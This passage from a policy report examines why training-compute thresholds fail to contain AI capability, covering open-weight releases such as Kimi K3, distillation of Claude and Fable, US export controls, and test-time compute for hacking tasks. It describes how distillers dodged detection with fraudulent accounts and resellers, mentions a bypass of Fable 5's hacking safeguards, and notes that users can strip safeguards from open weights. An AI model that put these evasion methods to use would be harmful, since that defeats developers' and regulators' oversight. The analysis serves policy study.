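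An average lag also hides large differences between tasks. Kimi K3, for example, showed no lag in front-end coding, which is work on the visible part of websites. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that it beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of that task. Moonshot launched K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July.

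Kimi K3 was much weaker at hacking than the strongest American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint test by the British and American institutes, using 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The strongest American models turned an average of 20 flaws into exploits that let an attacker run any code, while K3 managed none. K3 did complete a 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts, whereas the best closed models succeeded in six or seven.

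The two institutes published these results on 23 July, four days before the weights were due. They had found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. They could warn people about the model, but neither had the power to stop a Chinese company from publishing it.

### Developers that follow the rules and publish

Under the training-only regime, a developer can get permission for a large run, let inspectors watch all of it, and then publish the weights online. Nobody can recall the copies after that, and users can remove the developer's safeguards.

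One developer's caution does not stop a capability from spreading if another developer publishes a model that has it. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete cyberattacks by itself, only to selected defenders. The defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that by September anyone could download GLM-5.3, a model with similarly strong abilities. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu, but Epoch AI's scores of 160 for GLM-5.3 and 165 for Mythos Preview largely support their claim.

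Many open-weight models also stay below the existing legal thresholds. Epoch AI's index data include estimates of training compute:

| Model | Weights | Release | Training FLOP | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Closed | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Grok 4 | Closed | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 (speculative) | 147 |
| GPT-5 | Closed | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Open | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
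| Kimi K2.5 | Open | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

Kimi K2.5, released less than seven months after Grok 4, scored slightly higher with about 1/86 of the estimated compute. The difference would be large even if the estimate for Grok 4 were several times too high. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model from April 2026, took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP to train, 3% below the EU's threshold of 10^25. Kimi K3 is probably above the threshold, since a model with 104 billion active parameters passes it after 16 trillion training tokens. The MIRI draft agreement would have prohibited all of these training runs, but only in countries that joined.

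Better algorithms explain part of this efficiency. Another part may come from the closed models themselves, through distillation.

### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer trains one model, called the student, on the outputs of another, called the teacher. If the teacher is a closed model that belongs to someone else, the process goes roughly like this:

1. The developer prepares a large number of prompts in an area where the student is weak, such as programming.
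2. It sends them to the teacher and stores the answers, if possible with the reasoning behind them.
3. It throws out bad answers, for example code that fails its tests.
4. It trains the student to predict the remaining answers token by token, just as in ordinary training.

The teacher can also invent practice tasks, or grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning.

Training a model on another model's outputs takes much less compute than having it learn the same skill independently, because the student doesn't have to find the solutions. In reinforcement learning, a model may fail at a hard problem many times before it produces one good attempt to learn from. DeepSeek compared the two methods in January 2025, using a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. The model solved 73% of the problems in a difficult high-school mathematics contest after training on about 800,000 examples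 prepared with DeepSeek's R1. The same starting model solved 47% after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning without a teacher.

Suppose a developer collects 16 million answers of 2,000 tokens each, or 32 billion tokens. At $15 per million tokens, Moonshot's price for K3, the answers would cost $480,000. Training a student model with 32 billion active parameters on all of them would take 6 × 3.2 × 10^10 × 3.2 × 10^10, or about 6 × 10^21, FLOP, which is about a thousandth of the compute that went into Kimi K2.5. Sixteen H100s could do that in nine days at half their peak 16-bit speed. If the answers were ten times as long, the training would still fall below the MIRI draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training.

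Distillation lets a developer get more capability out of whatever training run it can afford or is allowed to do. The student model still needs its own pre-training, so distillation can't turn a tiny model into a frontier one.

Distillation is also hard to tell from ordinary use, since distillers want good answers just as other customers do. The 32 billion tokens in the example come to about 128 GB of text. A service with a million simultaneous users, like the one used earlier to calculate how long theft would take, sends out that much in about twenty minutes. Limits on outgoing data would therefore have to be severe enough to hurt ordinary customers. Checking that the text came from the model doesn't help either, because distillation uses the model's normal outputs.

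### The accusations of 2026

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude in violation of its terms. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

- MiniMax had over 13 million exchanges, mostly about programming and the use of software tools. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.
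- Moonshot had over 3.4 million, on similar subjects and on operating a computer. Later it tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning.
- DeepSeek had over 150,000. Some asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, and others used it to grade answers for reinforcement learning.

The three campaigns averaged fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking for expert data analysis, which looks harmless until variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. The companies bought access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed their requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic says it traced each campaign with high confidence, partly through technical data attached to the requests. Its count covers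 only what it detected on its own service.

After Kimi K3 appeared, the US government made a more specific accusation. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3. According to the Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology*, he said the company had built a platform that switched between several ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had threatened sanctions the day before.

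Moonshot had not responded by 23 July (Park 2026, *White House Alleges Moonshot AI Conducted ‘Covert Industrial Distillation’ of Anthropic’s Fable*). China's Ministry of Commerce did respond, flatly rejecting the claim that Chinese companies had distilled American models but arguing that distillation is common in both countries (CSET, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*).

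The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* finds some support for the accusation that K3 was trained on Claude's answers in the model's uneven skills. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would learn a lot about programming but very little about building exploits. K3's results fit that pattern, but Moonshot may just have chosen to train it on other things. K3.1 Pro's much better cybersecurity results a few months later suggest that blocking answers doesn't keep a skill from competitors for long.

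### How much of China's progress distillation explains

Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, argues that distillation explains less of Chinese progress than many people in Washington believe. Citing Interconnects, AI researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter, he writes that distillation helps Chinese companies get reasoning started in their models, but that they also do serious research of their own. He attributes the efficiency of DeepSeek's R1 mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, and says Moonshot developed its method for coordinating many agents itself. He therefore concludes that stopping large-scale distillation would "slow, not stop" Chinese developers.

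The timing of K3 supports him. By Raschka's dates, Fable 5 came out about five weeks before K3. Unless Moonshot had earlier access, it could have used Fable's answers only in the last stage of training, after it had designed and pre-trained the model.

Anthropic takes nearly the opposite view, that these companies' advances depend "in significant part" on American models. Just Security published a similar argument, that China's gains did not come from engineering alone. Fedasiuk also thinks distillation contributed something. They disagree about how much, and nobody outside the Chinese companies has the training records that could settle it.

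Anthropic also argues that distillation at scale requires advanced chips, which would be a reason to keep export controls. The argument is convincing for pre-training and for reinforcement learning with a teacher model as the grader. It is weaker for simple training on stored answers. In the example above, sixteen chips could finish that training in nine days.

Even a modest contribution from distillation is a problem for the training-only regime. A regulator who counts only the student's training compute misses the much larger run that produced its teacher. A developer below the threshold can therefore gain some of the capability of a model above it, and if the developer publishes the student's weights, anyone can use that capability. Fedasiuk considers a ban on distillation unenforceable because any customer can turn answers into training data. He would instead punish the fraud used to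 get the answers.

### The case for publishing weights

People can run open-weight models without sending any data to the developer and adapt them to their own work, which makes the models both useful and hard to control. AISI adds that the developer can't change or withdraw a model on which a user depends, and that some safety research, including its own, requires access to the weights. Open models can also be much cheaper. A long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

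Defenders also use models with published weights. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks defenses that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI calls that overstated, because a ransomware group can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

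So far the harm has been smaller than some people feared. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) revisits Lambert's claim, made earlier in the autumn, that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos in April. When he made the claim, GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month, and he saw little public evidence that much had changed. After a wave of serious software vulnerabilities in October, he largely stood by the claim but no longer thought "fine" was the right word for the expensive period of repairs he expects.

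A few weeks without a disaster is weak evidence, especially since victims often discover intrusions late. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes how researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes in six Firefox releases into working attacks before users had received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release. Lambert replies that building an exploit is only one step, and the attacker still has to get people to visit a malicious website. That limits the damage from a single exploit, but $1,000 is a low price for work that once required an expert.

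Another argument against restrictions is that they would move risk elsewhere without reducing it. If American developers had to keep their weights private, people who wanted an open model would use a Chinese one, and the United States would lose influence over how such models behave. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made a version of this argument after K3's release, writing that "the rest of the world won't play by our rules". Raschka's figures support it. The best Chinese open model was about three months ahead of the best American one, so an American ban on publication would not have kept the most capable open model from someone who wanted to misuse it.

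The argument is much weaker against a restriction that both countries enforce. Some misuse would then move to closed models, as it already has in places. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) mentions a New York Times report that Boko Haram militants in Nigeria use AI, mostly closed models, to plan attacks. The provider of a closed model at least has a chance to notice the misuse and cut off access.

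## Laws that treat weights as a controlled item

Governments can also regulate the weights, which the training-only regime does not cover. Export law is a natural tool because it already covers technical information as well as goods. The US Commerce Department has applied it to AI models twice. A January 2025 rule required licenses for some closed weights, but the department never enforced it. A June 2026 order to Anthropic took two models offline worldwide, and the department withdrew the order after 18 days.

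### Export classification 4E091

US export rules give each kind of controlled item a classification number. In the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created the number 4E091 for model weights. It was part of a much larger rule, mostly about chips, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) justifies the new controls by the risk that advanced models will help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction and support powerful cyberattacks.

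The classification covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. The count included later training as well as pre-training, according to *The Parting Blow*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. Companies needed a license to export these weights to any country. BIS would normally approve exports to 18 close partners, such as Japan and the United Kingdom, and refuse the rest. According to Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), companies based in the United States or a partner country could keep weights in most other countries without a license if the data center met security standards. China and other countries under a US arms embargo were excluded.

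One of those standards, as given in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), required operators to cap the data leaving through every interface that could give someone access to the weights. If the cap still let a thief extract the weights within six months, the interface had to be a narrow one, such as one that only runs the model. Extracting a file the size of Kimi K3's in six months would take about 0.8 megabits per second, enough to send text to some 900 people at the rate in Openzeka's test.

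BIS exempted published weights. Export rules generally don't apply to information that anyone can get and pass on, and BIS also judged that the benefits of open publication "currently outweigh the risks", in a passage that *The Open Weight Paradox* quotes. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) describes two further exemptions:

- A closed model needed no license if its training took fewer operations than that of the most powerful published model.
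- A closed model built on published weights needed none if the extra training stayed below 10^25 operations or 10% of the total, whichever was higher.

The exemption for weaker closed models makes sense, since a thief gains little from a model when a better one is free to download. But it also let foreign developers influence what the United States controlled. If a Chinese company had published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, every closed American model trained with less would have dropped out of the classification, even if it performed much better than the Chinese one.

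BIS believed in January 2025 that no existing model met the definition. By Epoch AI's speculative estimates, Grok 4 would have met it that summer, but GPT-5, a slightly stronger model, would not have.

Companies were supposed to comply with the rule from 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, until BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026. That document also confirms that nobody ever enforced the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists 4E091 among the provisions that BIS removed.

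### The June 2026 directive

On 12 June 2026, a few days after Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring a license before any foreign person could access Fable 5 or its more restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. The requirement applied worldwide and even to Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The 2025 rule had exempted regular employees of American and allied companies.

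Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026). Its other models stayed available.

Anthropic said the government was worried about a way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for hacking. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* reports that the company called the problem narrow and had received no detailed written explanation. Reuters then obtained the letter. According to Kim's (2026) *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*, the letter's stated concern is that military intelligence officers in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models.

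Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which Commerce sends privately to tell one company that it needs a license for something the published rules allow. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that Commerce has often sent such letters to chip companies about particular Chinese customers. An order covering every foreign national was unprecedented. According to the cybersecurity site HEAL Security, the letter cites a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on emerging technologies and a regulation that lets BIS require export licenses where there is an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use.

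### Whether using a hosted model is an export

It is doubtful that a foreigner who uses a model on an American server receives an export, as the directive assumed. US regulations define an export mainly as sending an item out of the country, or releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside it. When a customer in Paris asks Fable 5 a question, the customer gets text and the weights stay on the server. The 2025 rule was also more permissive about access. Although the weights needed a license, the rule's conditions for approved foreign data centers expressly allowed them to offer customers access to models through a programming interface.

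The argument for the directive rests on the purpose of export controls. An intelligence officer looking for software flaws wants the model's output, which a browser provides as well as a copy of the weights would. If the law covers only the weights, a company can lawfully sell a foreign army access to everything the model can do. According to Just Security, the 2018 act also lets Commerce require a license for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. An order against particular users engaged in such work wouldn't depend on whether access is an export, but it also wouldn't have stopped most of Anthropic's customers from using the models.

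Commerce ended the dispute without settling the legal question. It first allowed Anthropic to release the models to certain trusted partners. On 30 June, Lutnick wrote that a license was "no longer required" (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). The government never publicly explained why it had singled out Anthropic. Just Security mentions speculation that the order was connected to the Department of War's February decision to label the company a supply chain risk.

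The episode is an impressive demonstration of control. One letter was enough to get two of the world's strongest models shut down almost immediately, because their developer held the weights. The shutdown also briefly stopped distillation, which a rule about weights alone can't do. Moonshot could not have collected Fable's answers through ordinary accounts for about half of the five weeks between Fable 5's release and Kimi K3's launch.

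The benefit didn't last. AISI's tests of K3.1 Pro suggest that by November, less than five months after the directive, anyone could download a model with roughly the hacking ability that Commerce had tried to keep from all foreigners, and Lutnick could not cut off access by letter.

### The American debate over open weights

After the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, many people expected the government to put Chinese developers on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organizations that need a license to receive US goods and technology. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the government had not done so by mid-October. It describes a more selective policy that combines technical defenses against distillation, bans on government purchases and support for American open models.

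Adding Moonshot to the Entity List would have hurt the company more than it limited the spread of its models. The list restricts what people may send to a company on it. Downloading a file from that company is not an export, so Americans could have kept using its K3 model unless the government added a separate ban.

Technology companies argued against broad restrictions in an open letter that Microsoft (2026) published in August. They compared open-weight models to the open software on which American engineers built their companies, and said that US leadership depends more on a strong open ecosystem than on any one frontier model. They made a good case that openness has economic value, but a regulator would still have to decide what to do about a model with dangerous abilities.

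A more useful test is marginal risk, meaning how much danger an open release adds to what closed models already make possible. Regulators were urged to consider it in a 2023 policy brief by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford and Princeton, which ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions* calls the backbone of the policy conversation. The same reasoning applies to open models that are already available. By that standard, the government had little reason to stop Amazon from publishing Ergo, since better Chinese models were available for free. The case for restriction is much stronger for the first open model to reach a dangerous skill, as GLM-5.3 did in hacking.

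A marginal-risk test has a weakness when models improve in small steps. Each release may add little risk to the one before, so a regulator could approve ten in a row whose combined increase it would have refused at the start. A fixed limit on certain capabilities avoids this, but it blocks some releases that change almost nothing. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes an option between a ban and unrestricted publication, in which developers would choose from several degrees of openness according to where people will use a model and what the developers can show about its safety.

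### Weights as speech

American courts are especially suspicious of laws that require permission to publish. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* in 1999, a federal appeals court held that the source code of encryption software was protected speech and that the export licensing rules for it were unconstitutional. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules, so the decision never became binding. In *Junger v. Daley* in 2000, another appeals court also treated source code as protected expression.

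Both decisions depended on the fact that programmers read source code and exchange ideas through it. Nobody reads model weights that way, and training produces them without anyone choosing what they should express. But researchers publish weights so that others can study them, and a weights file is information even if people need a computer to use it. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unsettled whether the First Amendment protects weights, but recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections.

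The Supreme Court set out such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. It required the censor to decide quickly, go to court promptly and bear the burden of proof. A regulator could meet those conditions with a deadline of a few weeks and a published standard for refusing a license. A private letter with no public explanation, like the one Anthropic received, probably would not meet them if it forbade a developer to publish.

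### Europe and China

The EU requires no license to publish weights either, but it regulates developers who publish them. The AI Act exempts developers of open-source models from some paperwork, such as preparing technical documentation for regulators. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose systemic risk, and their developers have the full set of duties whether or not they publish the weights. Those duties probably apply to Moonshot if it offers K3 in the EU.

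The European Commission can also ask a provider, under threat of a fine, to withdraw or recall a model. This power works badly for open-weight models because a provider can withdraw an online service but not files on other people's machines. The EU's 2025 code of practice reflects this limit by requiring signatories to protect the weights of their systemic-risk models only until they publish or delete them. Signatories also need not protect a model that is less capable than one the public can already download. The US rule had a similar exemption, but it compared models by training compute rather than capability.

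China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover services that companies offer to the public in mainland China. They don't require a license to publish weights for users abroad. China could impose one through its export controls on technology, which have covered some recommendation algorithms since 2020. But Chinese companies kept publishing frontier-scale models throughout 2026, so the government evidently hasn't used that power to stop them.

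### What each point of control can reach

A government that wants to limit an open-weight model can act against its developer, the sites that distribute it, the companies that run it or the people who use it. Khawam argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of a model, "but only at the right chokepoints".

| Point of control | Whom the rule can reach | What escapes |
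|---|---|---|
| Before publication | Developers in the country, while few copies exist | Models from other countries |
| Download site | Large public sites | Existing copies, file-sharing networks |
| Cloud provider | Companies that sell access to the model | Private machines, small rentals, foreign providers |
| User | Public agencies, contractors and large firms | Individuals and criminals with their own hardware |

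A regulator can keep a model's weights contained if it refuses their release before publication. A law could also require developers to offer a model online for some time before publishing its weights, while they can still switch it off. Moonshot did this voluntarily with K3 for 11 days, which gave the British and American institutes time for a first assessment. A month would allow better tests, and a regulator with the power to refuse publication would give developers a reason to fix what the testers found.

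Once K3's weights are on a download site, people can copy them within hours, so a government removal order issued the next day would come too late. Users also make compressed and fine-tuned versions, which a site will miss if it looks only for exact copies of the original. Removal still makes a model harder to find, but this affects casual users more than it affects people determined to misuse the model.

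Bans on users work best when the users need something from the supplier. In 2024 the Commerce Department banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States and from updating existing copies. Antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates, so the ban affected even customers who would have ignored it. K3 needs no updates, so its users could ignore a ban and keep running it. Large companies would obey because they have auditors and a lot to lose. A criminal with a server at home would have little reason to, and the police would have no easy way to find the server.

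After a model's weights are published, a government has the most influence through cloud providers. Few people own hardware that runs a frontier-scale model quickly, so most users pay someone else to run it. A company that sells access to K3 has to advertise, so it is easy to find. If every such company stopped, people with only a home server would wait hundreds of times longer for large jobs.

Some customers would rent machines and load the weights themselves, so the cloud company may know only that they rented accelerators. The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips won't cover such rentals, because it applies to data centers that provide companies from China and other embargoed countries with at least the equivalent of about 760 H100s, far more than K3 needs.

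A complete ban on American hosting would also send law-abiding customers to providers abroad, including Moonshot itself, where US authorities can see even less. Rules for hosts would avoid part of that problem. A host sees the requests it processes, just as the developer of a closed model does, so the law could require it to check its customers' identities, refuse dangerous requests and report serious misuse. Those duties would restore some of the safeguards lost when the model's weights became public, though the safeguards would apply only to people who use a host that obeys the law.

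## Raising capability with more computing at the time of use

Anyone running a model can often get better results by letting it compute for longer on each task, without changing its weights. Researchers call this extra computation test-time compute. The training-only regime does not cover it, on the assumption that a model's capability at the end of training roughly limits what anyone can get out of it later.

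### Reasoning, repeated attempts, search and agents

The simplest method is to have the model generate more text before it answers. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in late 2024, work through a problem in text, detect some of their mistakes and change their approach. By the approximation for inference compute, generating 50,000 tokens of reasoning takes a hundred times as much compute as generating a 500-token answer. Ruiloba Portilla reports that on some science and mathematics tests, an ordinary model would have needed ten times the training compute to do as well as a reasoning model of similar scale. Longer reasoning helps most with problems that people also solve in steps, and helps little when a question depends on a fact the model never learned.

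A user can also run the model many times on the same problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then:

- chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, and a 99% chance in 500. The user still has to find the right answer among the wrong ones, which Bay and Yearick (2026) argue in *When More Sampling Hurts* is the real bottleneck. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, a user who picks the most common answer becomes more likely to choose the wrong one as the number of attempts grows.

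Separate attempts also use up compute that could have gone into a single long attempt. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, using six OpenAI and Anthropic models. Splitting a fixed budget into ten attempts raised the share of Humanity's Last Exam questions with at least one right answer from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the share rose only from 63% to 65%, and three of the newer models did better with a single long attempt.

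Search is more selective, because a program explores several possible next steps, estimates which are promising and continues from those. AlphaGo Zero owed much of its strength to this method. Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference*, a 2023 analysis by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson, measured how far search can replace training in the board game Hex. For weaker players, about 40 times more search made up for a tenfold cut in training compute, but near perfect play, extra search could no longer make up for less training. Language models can also search over lines of reasoning if they have a reliable way to judge unfinished work. A mathematical model in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) suggests that extra inference beats extra training when the judge is good and the task fairly easy, and that this advantage shrinks as tasks get harder.

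Agents combine all these methods. An agent runs a model in a loop with tools such as a code editor, and can hand parts of the job to other copies of the model. When the record of its work gets too long, the scaffolding replaces the older part with a summary, so a run can continue for millions of tokens. In the conference poster *The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi notes that one task can involve hundreds of model calls and warns that the combined inference can far exceed the compute used for training. Inference for all of a model's users together can exceed it, but inference for one task is very unlikely to. A billion tokens from gpt-oss-120b take about 10^19 FLOP, or 1/500,000 of its training compute. One H100 could do that much arithmetic in about six hours, so a regulator is unlikely to spot a single dangerous task by the compute it uses.

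### Why checking matters

Test-time compute is most useful when something other than the model can check whether an answer is right. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly, and in half the runs told them after each submission whether it was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, submissions after the first raised the success rate by 25 percentage points with this feedback and 9 without it. Even the 9-point figure overstates the gain, because the researchers counted any correct submission, whether or not the model would have chosen it as its final answer. Feedback made no significant difference on FrontierMath, but that test used only 12 problems and could easily have missed a real effect.

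Hacking is unusually well suited to repeated attempts. An attacker can install a copy of the target software and have a program test every candidate exploit against it, so each failure sets the attacker back very little. In 2023, Epoch AI named hacking as one of the few important tasks where answers might be easy to check. Someone who wants to make a pathogen has to test a model's advice in a laboratory, which takes much longer, so having a thousand different answers is far less useful.

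### How much training the extra inference replaces

Epoch AI estimated several exchange rates between the two kinds of compute, and later work has added to them:

| Source | Kind of task | Extra inference | Training compute it replaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 | Most language tasks | 10 to 100 times | About 10 times |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | Reasoning in steps | 100 to 1,000 times | About 100 times |
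| Epoch AI, 2023 | Answers that are cheap to check | 100,000 to 1,000,000 times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| Ord, 2025 | Hypothetical example | 10,000 times | 1,000 times |
| Ruiloba Portilla, 2026 | Graduate-level science questions | 14 times, counted in tokens | 10 times |

Epoch AI's figures predate reasoning models and come from systems such as AlphaCode, a 2022 system for competitive programming. The figure for easily checked answers is the least certain, because Epoch AI extended its curve over twice the range of the data and had low confidence in the result. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) presents much the same rates to lawmakers. The two papers count as one estimate because Villalobos worked on both and the second cites the first. The later paper adds a programming benchmark on which 1,000 times more inference compute was worth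 more than 100 times the training compute.

Ruiloba Portilla's more recent estimate contains an arithmetic error. He says that using one order of magnitude less training compute requires about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference. In his data, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70% on the whole of the science test GPQA Diamond, while models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300. The ratio is 14.4, which may be where the 1.4 came from, but it equals 1.16 orders of magnitude. The correction makes inference a somewhat better substitute for training than he thought, though the estimate rests on one score on one test.

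Counting tokens also tends to overstate how much inference compute the substitution takes, because a model with less training compute is often smaller and does less arithmetic per token. If developers choose the model size that makes the best use of their compute, the number of parameters grows roughly with the square root of training compute. A model with a tenth of the training compute then has about a third of the parameters, so 14.4 times as many tokens take only about 4.6 times as many FLOP.

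Developers don't follow that rule closely. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about a ninth of the training compute of gpt-oss-120b, but it has 3.6 billion active parameters to the larger model's 5.1 billion, so each token takes only 30% less compute. At that rate, 14.4 times as many tokens take about ten times the FLOP. An extra order of magnitude of inference compute would then replace roughly one order of magnitude of training compute.

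### Whether the gains level off first

Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses 10,000 times more inference compute to perform like one trained with 10^27 FLOP. It would fall below the EU threshold and both American thresholds, yet match a model trained with ten times as much compute as the American thresholds.

The exchange rate between training and inference in this example is reasonable. At Ruiloba Portilla's stated rate of 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference per order of magnitude of training, the jump would take about 16,000 times more inference. At the corrected rate, it would take about 3,000 times more. Ord also cites a looser rule that ten times more inference is worth 3 to 10 times more training. Under that rule, the jump would take anywhere from 1,000 to two million times more inference.

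Using 10,000 times as much compute on an answer is less expensive than it sounds. For gpt-oss-120b, 10,000 times the compute of a 1,000-token answer is ten million tokens, which cost about $50 in the earlier comparison of training and use. The main dispute is whether a model keeps improving its answer over that many tokens.

Ruiloba Portilla sorted public results on four benchmarks by the number of tokens each run used, then averaged the ten best scores in each token range. In every half-year he examined, the gains in scores diminished as the number of tokens rose. He concludes that each level of training compute probably has a limit on performance that more inference can't raise, which weakens Ord's argument.

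His data can't locate that ceiling well. The curves connect results from different models, so a low score at a high token count may come from a wordy model and is weak evidence of how a better one would use the same budget. Scores on the easier tests also have to flatten as they approach 100%. Most importantly, he acknowledges that he didn't study repeated attempts with selection, the method for which Epoch AI saw gains continue longest.

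The two gpt-oss models give a cleaner comparison, because OpenAI released them together. The larger one scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained about five times as much from each increase in tokens as the smaller one. On tau2-bench, which simulates customer service, the smaller one gained more. Ruiloba Portilla suggests that small models benefit on easy tasks and large ones on hard tasks. The evidence for this is limited, because the comparison covers only one pair of models. His appendix also shows that each line connects only two points, for low and high reasoning effort, which is enough to show that a model improved but not that it reached a plateau. If the pattern does hold more widely, it would be reassuring, since dangerous tasks tend to be hard.

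Other studies have found that a single model's performance can plateau as its budget grows. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) puts the limit for Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, at about 112,000 tokens of context on search tasks. Beyond that, a larger budget brought no statistically significant improvement.

Ord accepts that gains from extra inference compute often stop after a few orders of magnitude and that going further takes substantial research, but he expects companies to do it. He points out that OpenAI's o3 could already use 10,000 times more compute than the smaller o1-mini. A developer that knows it must stay below a training threshold could also plan for heavy inference from the start. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) finds that, for a fixed amount of training compute, such a developer should build a smaller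 model, train it on more text and sample from it repeatedly. Gains from inference may therefore continue further in models designed this way than in existing models that were not.

### Long tasks in 2026

Newer tests of agents support Ord more than the question-and-answer benchmarks do. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), the institute and the security company Irregular gave models much larger token budgets than usual on hacking tasks. In AISI's tests, each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points to the success rate. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Older models gained less from the larger budgets. A 50-million-token run cost about $10 on average.

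AISI later expressed the effect as a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the best models' time horizon on hacking tasks rises from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours, as AISI reported in May. Still, a regulator who relied on results at 2.5 million tokens would have badly underestimated these models.

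Long tasks need many tokens even when everything goes well. AISI looked at the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each task and found that the tokens required grow roughly in proportion to the time a person would take. If a test's token budget is too small, the longest tasks are therefore the first ones a model will appear unable to do. No model finished the 32-step network attack, about 20 hours' work for an expert, with fewer than 30 million tokens. In a test by Epoch AI, one model used up to a billion tokens to rebuild existing software that would have taken an engineer weeks.

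McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, show how much the benefit varies by subject:

| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Raised budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
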